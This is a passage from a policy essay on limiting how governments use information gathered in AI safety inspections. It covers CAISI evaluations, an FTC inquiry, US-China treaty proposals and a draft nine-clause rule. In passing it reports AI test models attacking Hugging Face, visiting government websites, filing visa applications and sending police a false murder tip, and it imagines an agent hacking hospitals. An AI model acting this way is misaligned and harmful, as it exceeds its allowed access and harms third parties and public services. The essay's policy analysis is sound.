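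People who change jobs pose a similar risk. In April 2026 a former Anthropic researcher became head of CAISI, which tests models from Anthropic and its competitors. The White House asked him to resign within days, which some officials attributed to its feud with Anthropic. Federal rules generally keep new officials out of specific matters involving an employer they left in the past year, but officials still remember any competitor's results they have seen, and they take that knowledge with them if they leave CAISI for a developer. No public case shows that anyone has exploited such knowledge, and a government that refused to hire from developers would struggle to find people who understood the models.

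### "American AI dominates"

The best-documented commercial use of a government's test results involves DeepSeek, a Chinese company. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation which found that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American models in "performance, cost, security and adoption", according to NIST's announcement. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that the report showed "American AI dominates". MLex's *DeepSeek models bring security, censorship risks, US CAISI analysis finds* (2025) also quotes him as saying that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". In a social media post quoted by Tom's Hardware, he said his department was helping to ensure "continued U.S. leadership in AI".

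Lutnick was plainly using the evaluation to promote American industry, and its measures suited this purpose. A customer might want to know how easily a model can be hijacked, but the evaluation also covered price and market share, which a safety check doesn't need to include. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, whose job includes promoting American business. When Lutnick dropped "Safety" from the centre's name in 2025, the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* called the centre "pro-innovation".

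However, this was not misuse of inspection-derived information, because DeepSeek publishes its models' weights and CAISI could test them without special access. A limit on the use of confidential data would not have applied. A foreign developer might still consider Lutnick's statements before letting CAISI see an unreleased model.

CAISI's later evaluations are also evidence that it doesn't publish only results that flatter American companies. In November 2025 it called Kimi K2 Thinking, from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release (NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*). It then found that DeepSeek V4 came close to the best American models on several tests. In NIST's figures, DeepSeek V4 Pro matched OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 96% on one set of competition mathematics problems and beat Anthropic's Opus 4.6 by 97% to 92% on another.

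DeepSeek did much worse than GPT-5.5 on hacking challenges (32% against 71%) and on PortBench, a private software test that CAISI built (44% against 78%). Keeping the test private stops developers from training on its questions, so the PortBench gap may reveal a weakness that public tests miss. But outsiders have to trust that the Commerce Department chose fair questions.

### Does enforcement discourage candour?

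The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating AI companies. Much of what it is investigating became public because the companies disclosed it. OpenAI reported the attack on Hugging Face and its models' unexpected visits to government websites, including the Census Bureau's, according to Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*.

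On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands, each more than 50 pages long, for documents on incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) reports that the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October. By early November the FTC had announced no action against either company, and an investigation does not establish that a company broke the law. Using safety records to enforce consumer law is also different from using them to win a contract dispute.

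The inquiry could nevertheless make companies more careful about what they write down. It also covers METR (Capelouto and Gold, 2026, *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*). METR could publish its account of the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI had let reviewers into its offices to read transcripts. If developers expect the FTC to obtain a reviewer's notes, they may admit the next reviewer on narrower terms, or have their lawyers hire that reviewer and claim that the findings are privileged.

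So far, disclosure has continued. On 8 October, eight days after the FTC confirmed its inquiry, Anthropic told the State Department that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form. It also published a report confirming that a model had sent a false tip about a murder to the Philadelphia police. These disclosures are only weak evidence that the inquiry did not silence the company, because the State Department and the police had their own records and might have discovered the source without Anthropic's help. Nobody outside the companies can count the incidents they have not disclosed.

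Both companies had sometimes been slow to tell the government about incidents even before the investigators arrived, according to a report by the technology site Ars Technica that Infobae cites. Anthropic later warned potential investors that it would probably remain under disproportionate government scrutiny, and that the inquiry could force it to change its models. A company selling shares has legal reasons to mention every such risk, so the warning does not show that Anthropic intends to report less.

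After Anthropic's disclosure, Trump's task force declared that notification was "not optional" and told companies to cooperate fully with federal and state law enforcement. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, print the full statement and note that it names no penalty for failing to report. The statement also offers no protection to companies that report. A company that comes forward therefore gives investigators evidence to avoid the risk of an unspecified penalty.

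Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, also leads the task force with Michael and the director of national intelligence. When the FTC compels companies to produce documents, federal law lets it share them with other federal law enforcement agencies that promise to keep them confidential and use them only for law enforcement. That promise limits how the documents can be used, but it is less effective when one person holds both roles, because he can act on what he has read without transferring a document. There is no evidence that Ferguson has done this.

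### The case against use limits

Besides protecting innocent companies, a use limit can protect a company that has done something wrong. A developer's own records are often the only proof of what it knew about a danger and when. American states won huge settlements from tobacco companies in the 1990s partly because internal papers showed how much the companies had known about the harm from smoking. If a use limit had let the government draw on those papers only to improve cigarettes, the companies might have paid much less.

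The argument applies to rogue AI agents. A company may blame an incident on the model behaving unpredictably. Ferguson said in September that companies must answer for the harm their chatbots cause, and that reviews of the logs had shown the systems following instructions rather than acting on their own. Whether he is right depends on what the logs contain. A rule that kept the logs from the FTC, or from a firm whose network an agent had damaged, would leave the developer's account unchallenged.

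Under a strict rule against derivative use, a company that expected trouble could send the government a huge report covering every embarrassing record it held, then argue that any later case against it must have started from the report. The prosecution of Oliver North collapsed over a similar argument, even though the prosecutors had shielded themselves from his testimony to Congress.

Limits can also hide dangers from people who need to know about them. In June 2026 administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they carried out the new executive order. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) objects that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives the government's auditors no role. Security staff at companies that run power stations or hospitals may never learn how a model scored. Hickok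 also argues that such secrecy makes it easier for the administration to intervene against particular companies, so it may encourage the coercion that developers fear.

Her objection is to confidentiality rules, and a use limit could be written to allow public warnings. But a clause restricting data to "evaluation purposes" might accidentally forbid them, and a cautious official would probably read it that way.

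The same caution can stop one agency from warning another about a threat. In August 2001 the FBI was looking for Khalid al-Mihdhar, an al-Qaeda member who had entered the United States. An agent investigating al-Qaeda crimes wanted to join the search, but headquarters told him that rules separating intelligence from criminal investigations prevented it. Two weeks later, al-Mihdhar helped to hijack the aircraft that hit the Pentagon. The commission that investigated the attacks found that the rules were less strict than officials had believed. The mistake is a reason to write clear rules, but it also shows that officials under pressure tend to treat a complicated limit as a complete ban.

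This problem is hardest to solve for buying decisions. If a safety test showed that a model gave false answers to military users, the Pentagon would be foolish to keep buying it, but a ban on using test results in contract decisions would force it to. Judge Lin accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose its supplier, but she found the wider punishment illegal, including the demand that contractors cut their ties with Anthropic. A use limit could likewise allow the government to choose its supplier and forbid wider punishment, although a department that wanted to punish a company could often describe its decision as an ordinary choice of supplier.

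### Protecting the report but not the harm

One answer to the complaint about liability is to protect a company's prompt report while leaving the company responsible for what it did. A 2005 American law takes this approach with hospitals. A hospital can send its analysis of a medical error to an outside safety organisation, and a patient's lawyer cannot demand that analysis. The patient's medical record is not protected, so the patient can still use it to prove what happened.

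A 2022 law on cyber incidents at companies that run critical infrastructure takes a similar approach. Courts may not admit a company's report to CISA as evidence, and regulators generally may not punish the company based on information they obtained only from the report. Investigators and people who sue can still obtain the company's ordinary records. If a company fails to report, CISA can subpoena the information and pass it to prosecutors, which gives companies another reason to report.

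If the same rule covered AI incidents, Anthropic's message to the State Department could not be used against the company, but the model's logs could. The FTC could demand those logs, and the Philadelphia police could seek compensation for wasted work. Investigators who had seen the report would know which logs to ask for, which would weaken the protection. A developer facing a large fine might still decide not to report an incident.

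Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in 2025, would shield developers from some lawsuits over errors their products make when professionals such as doctors use them, provided the developers publish technical documentation and have not been reckless. This gives companies a stronger reason to disclose, but it removes their liability for the harm itself, so an injured patient might be able to sue only the doctor.

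Neither kind of protection would restrain an intelligence agency or a contracting officer, who can act on a report without going to court.

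## What would a workable use limit for AI inspections say?

Intelligence agencies would do much of the checking under any AI agreement between the United States and China, so a use limit would have to restrain them as well as the inspectors. One recent proposal would give the agencies everything that inspectors collect, while another would have inspectors collect and keep as little as possible and let the inspected country verify that they do.

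### Everything to both capitals

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than people at every mental task. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that expects such a system to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with today's methods. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a third of the number used to train DeepSeek's V3 model. Runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. A technical body would coordinate the checks under an Executive Council, whose only members at first would be the United States and China.

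Under Article X, the technical body must give both governments everything it receives or generates, including declarations, monitoring data and inspection results, without filtering or withholding any of it. Scher and colleagues believe that both governments will insist on verification based on their own analysis, and that two independent checks are safer than one.

The draft protects secrets mainly by controlling what inspectors can see and take away. Inspectors may read a laboratory's training code and data under supervision but may not remove data or storage devices. Sensitive data centres, such as military ones, could have more automatic monitoring and fewer foreign visitors. Neither government would get a model it had not trained unless the owner agreed.

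These protections are hard to reconcile with the ban on filtering. After a challenge inspection, inspectors may pass to the Executive Council only what is pertinent to the agreement, but the Council's two members are also entitled to everything the technical body holds. The two rules are compatible only if inspectors discard irrelevant material before the body receives it. The draft is also unclear about models. A country must give the technical body saved versions of a model on request, and the body may not withhold anything from the United States or China. The article that keeps models from other governments is more specific and would probably prevail, but a company would want more certainty that its main product is protected.

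None of the draft's fifteen articles sets a general limit on what the two governments may do with the information. Article XII even lets a country sabotage, seize or bomb AI hardware as a last resort, if it has credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence. Each country must also send the technical body a register of its chip clusters and their locations at least every 90 days. That register would make a good target list, and Scher and colleagues partly intend this. They argue that clusters in known places are easier to disable and that this prospect deters cheating. The draft forbids using such an attack as a pretext for wider war aims, and the Executive Council would review any attack afterwards. But the Council decides by consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself.

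The plan's designers accept leaks of sensitive information as one of its drawbacks because they think the alternative is much worse. A ban on large training runs would also make stolen methods less useful, at least until the ban ended.

### Filterability

Daley's *Proving the Negative* starts from a more modest agreement, in which both countries keep developing AI but declare their largest training runs. A country that is still competing has more reason to guard its methods. Daley therefore proposes "filterability", which requires that inspectors can get the answer about compliance separately from everything else they might learn, and that the inspected country can check what the inspectors collected, kept and disclosed.

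A technical body would specify in advance what each monitoring device could reveal beyond the compliance answer. It would then test how much information leaked when a monitor repeated its questions or combined the answers with other data. It would also limit how long anyone could keep the data, and it would give the host records that an auditor could check.

Filterability is meant to slow a vicious circle. A host that fears what its rival might infer will hand over less, which leaves the rival less sure that the host is complying. Critics in the rival country then demand more intrusive inspections, which makes the host more afraid. Better AI tools can speed up this cycle because they help a monitor find both cheating and secrets in the same data.

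Daley calls it a conjecture that monitoring of AI computing could meet this standard against a hostile state, and thinks some leakage is unavoidable. Under the proposal by Scher and colleagues, it would also be easier to persuade each government that nobody was hiding evidence from it, a serious advantage over a scheme that filters information.

### A rule in nine clauses

A use limit that drew on both proposals and took account of the weaknesses of earlier agreements might read as follows. The time limits are only examples.

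1. *Purposes.* A party may use inspection-derived information only to judge compliance, to argue a dispute about compliance and to carry out the responses listed in the agreement. It may not use the information to choose military targets, to gain leverage in other disputes or to help a company.
2. *Minimum data.* Inspectors collect only the items listed for each question. A party that wants another item must show, through a joint test, that inspectors cannot answer the question without it.
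3. *Custody.* Raw data stay at the inspected site under both sides' seals. Each government's analysts may read them there but not copy them. The inspection body keeps its notes and findings.
4. *Onward transfer.* Nobody gives the information to another agency, state or company without the host's written consent, except that the body may report a breach to all members. These duties continue after the agreement ends. A party that withdraws must return or destroy what it holds.
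5. *Derivative use.* Anyone who has read the raw data stays out of military targeting, export controls and trade talks concerning the host for two years. If a later action closely matches what inspectors saw, the government that took it must prove that it had another source.
6. *Logs and audit.* The body records every item it collects and everyone who reads it. The host receives the list of items immediately and the list of readers when the inspection closes. Outside auditors check both.
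7. *Deletion.* The body destroys its notes after two years and keeps a cryptographic fingerprint of each raw record. The host keeps the sealed originals for ten years.
8. *Remedies.* A panel on which neither side has a vote may remove officials, replace inspectors and order compensation. It may not suspend inspections.
9. *Imminent danger.* The head of the body may warn people who can prevent deaths or regain control of an AI system, if waiting for consent would make the warning too late. She gives them only what they need, tells the host at the same time and publishes her reasons within 30 days.

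### What inspectors could learn and keep

The purposes have to be in the binding text, because the Open Skies Treaty stated its purposes only in the preamble and left governments to argue about them. The ban on choosing targets would meet resistance from those who, like Scher and colleagues, think an agreement needs the threat of force behind it. A raid takes time to plan, so permission to attack as a last resort implies permission to plan beforehand. But a host that expects its declarations to reach an air force has a reason to declare less. The ban would not reduce what inspectors see, so it would not weaken detection, though it might weaken deterrence. Any loss of deterrence may be small, because Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 advanced chips without help from inspections.

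The minimum-data clause weakens detection the most. A cheat who knows the list can hide a violation in data that inspectors may not ask for, and an unexpected incident may raise questions the list doesn't cover. The joint test lets inspectors add an item for a technical reason, while making it harder for a politician to demand one merely out of distrust for the other side. But tests take time, and a cheat could finish training in the meantime. Daley points out that discovery comes too late to serve as a warning once a laboratory has trained and copied the model.

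Challenge inspections could fill some of the gap. The 2025 draft allows up to 20 a year in each country, but each one requires the Executive Council's consensus, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection of its own sites. A workable agreement would not give the country to be inspected a vote.

The two proposals come closest to a compromise on custody. The United States and China would not trust an international secretariat's account of the data, especially after UNSCOM, but they could rely on their own analysts reading the original data. The 2025 draft already requires inspectors to read training data under supervision, and the custody clause would extend that to other raw data. This would slow the analysts down and make it harder for them to compare the data with satellite pictures and intercepted messages, which they could not safely bring to a rival's data centre. They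 could still give the inspection body a tip and ask it to look again. If the parties also tapped the data centre's network cables, the recordings would stay there under the same seals.

Deletion matters because a government may later have AI tools that can extract far more from old data. But deletion could destroy evidence of a long violation, which inspectors can sometimes detect only by comparing records from several years. The risk is smaller if the host keeps the sealed originals and the body keeps a fingerprint of each one, because the host could not then change a record without the body noticing. The host could still claim to have lost the originals, so the agreement would have to treat a missing record as a breach. Deletion could not be fully verified, because nobody could prove that an intelligence agency had destroyed a secret copy.

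### What governments could do with it

The ban on onward transfer follows a common practice among intelligence agencies that Scher and colleagues call the "third party rule." An agency that receives a secret may pass it on only if the agency that supplied it agrees. Smaller countries would object that they had to trust findings they could not check. A host could also use its veto to hide proof of cheating, so the clause lets the body report a breach to everyone. The ban would weaken detection, because allies with useful expertise would see less of the data.

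A country that wanted to leave the 2025 draft agreement would have to give 12 months' notice and remove or disable its larger chip clusters. The draft has no rule on the information the country had already received. This gap is serious because methods that were of little use during a ban would become valuable as soon as the ban ended. The notice period would at least give auditors time to check the files.

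Secrecy duties also need an exception for people who report cheating or misuse to the body. The draft agreement voids any confidentiality contract that would stop someone from reporting a violation, and promises whistleblowers asylum. The chemical weapons rules had no such exception when two inspectors disputed the Douma report.

The derivative-use clause faces the most practical resistance. AI experts with security clearances are scarce, and a government may not be able to spare them from its export-control office for two years. If the best of them refused to inspect as a result, inspections would detect fewer violations. A government also has little reason to show foreigners its target list, even to prove its innocence. It could deposit a cryptographic commitment to the list before inspections begin and later open only the disputed entry. That would show whether the target was already on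 the list, but not whether inspectors' notes helped the pilots hit it. No government is known to have tried this.

Logs let the host see what inspectors took, which is half of what Daley means by filterability. But a log of who read which record could warn a cheating host that inspectors had become suspicious. Delaying that log until the inspection closes removes most of the harm to detection. The delay also means the host learns of improper reading only after the inspection, and the auditors become another group who know the host's secrets.

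The usual response to a breach of trust is to stop cooperating, as Iran did after the attacks of 2025. But the remedies clause does not let the panel suspend inspections, because a cheating host could then invent a leak to get rid of inspectors. Replacing inspectors loses some experience but lets inspections continue. The United States and China may well reject a panel they cannot veto. If they do, the remedies would depend on each government's willingness to punish its own officials, and a host should assume that they will not work in a serious dispute.

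Remedies also would not stop a government that had already decided on war. The useful clauses against such a government are the clauses on minimum data, custody and deletion, because they reduce the information it holds when it breaks its promises.

The exception for imminent danger is the only clause that could make responses faster. In the 2025 draft, the head of the technical body may share details with governments or the public if this may be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. The head can issue a warning this way but cannot authorise an attack. Naming one person avoids delay while committees argue about who decides. But reducing the chance of extinction is the purpose of the whole agreement, so almost any disclosure could qualify. A narrower test, tied to a danger that cannot wait, is harder to abuse, but the head might wrongly hesitate over a serious threat that develops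 slowly.

### Checking a declared training run

Suppose China declares a training run of 8 × 10²³ operations on 1,000 H100 chips, and American inspectors have to confirm that it stays below the draft's limit of 10²⁴. They count the chips and see the run start and finish 15 days apart.

That is not enough, because the inspectors need to know how fast the chips actually worked. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 16 of these chips working at half their maximum speed would need about two years to reach the limit. A thousand chips would therefore reach it in about 12 days at half speed, or 6 days at full speed. In 15 days at full speed, they could do about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations, well over the limit.

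If the declaration is accurate, the chips averaged about 31% of their maximum speed. This figure clears the laboratory, but it also suggests that the laboratory's software or network is slowing the chips. An American official might be able to use the figure, together with a diagram of how the chips are connected, to work out which imported part China most needs.

A sealed meter that reported only whether the run had exceeded the limit would keep the 31% figure secret. Without a meter that both sides trust, the inspectors have to see the speed, and only the clauses limiting its later use can protect China.

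| What inspectors need | What they would also learn | Clauses that deal with it |
|---|---|---|
| Number and location of chips | What to bomb, and how much computing power the country can mobilise | Purposes, onward transfer |
| Whether the run passed the limit | How efficiently the laboratory uses its chips | Minimum data, derivative use |
| How the chips are connected | Bottlenecks and dependence on imported parts | Custody, derivative use |
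| Training code | The laboratory's methods | Custody, onward transfer |
| Training data | Trade secrets, personal records and perhaps classified material | Minimum data, custody |
| Saved versions of the model | The model itself | Custody, logs |
| Dates of training runs | How quickly the laboratory is working | Minimum data, deletion |
| Interviews with engineers | Who the key people are | Purposes, custody |

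The code is the hardest item to protect, since an engineer who reads a clever method cannot forget it. How much this matters depends on the agreement. The 2025 draft lets monitored runs use only approved techniques, so any new method inspectors find is a violation. Under Daley's plan, laboratories keep inventing new methods, so inspecting the code could reveal years of work.

The 2025 draft would let American and Chinese officials interview researchers who had worked on restricted subjects and monitor where they were employed. Whether or not Iran's charge against the IAEA is true, a file of names and workplaces would be useful to an assassin. To protect the researchers, the inspection body could keep their names under seal and use codes in its reports.

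### When the inspector is the developer's own government

A government that tests models at home also passes laws, buys software and runs an army, so the list of permitted purposes has to be longer. Officials should be allowed to use the data to enforce the law under which they got it, warn the public and decline to buy a faulty model. The limit should still forbid using the data to punish the developer for something unrelated, such as criticising a minister.

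A company can take its own government to court, but it cannot expel that government's inspectors as a state can expel foreign ones. The burden of proof in the derivative-use clause would be more useful in domestic inspections, because a judge can order an agency to open its files. That burden should cover only the report that a developer makes, not its ordinary logs.

Custody rules have to keep inspection information from other agencies of the same government. The safest holder is a body with no military, intelligence or purchasing role, much as NASA collects pilots' safety reports in place of the aviation regulator. However, such a body may miss a threat that an intelligence analyst would recognise. The long-term danger is repeal rather than withdrawal, so the best protection is to delete the information early, before a legislature can lift the limit.

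An international agreement could even create this problem. The 2025 draft requires each country to give the technical body the training code and data behind its companies' larger runs. To comply, a government might collect these from a private company that competes with a state-backed one. The clauses that protect a country from its rival would protect the company only if they also applied to the company's own government.

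### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have not agreed to inspect each other's AI. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reports that they also agreed to create a channel for urgent messages about AI incidents.

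Before the leaders met in Shenzhen, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). Governments can share these methods without revealing any company's results. Incident alerts would be more sensitive, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements had not settled who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

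The summit on 19 November seems to have left this open. Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In its account, China promised more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). None of these accounts mentions a rule on confidentiality or on how either government may use what the other tells it. Trump also said the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI, which makes an inspection agreement unlikely soon.

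Both governments already have ways to exploit each other's weak points. Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department moved to tighten China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese users rent in other countries. China had suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but the suspension was due to expire later that month. Inspectors who learned which chip or metal a rival's data centres lacked could make either kind of pressure more effective.

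The incident channel could have a use limit long before anyone agrees to inspections. Suppose an American company's AI agent breaks into Chinese hospitals through an unknown flaw in their routers. A useful warning from Washington has to identify the flaw, and Chinese intelligence could then exploit that flaw against hospitals elsewhere. The two governments could promise to use alerts only to protect systems and investigate the incident, and to tell the router's manufacturer about the flaw at once. Neither could fully verify that the other kept its promise, but once the manufacturer fixed the flaw, the alert would be of little use to an attacker.
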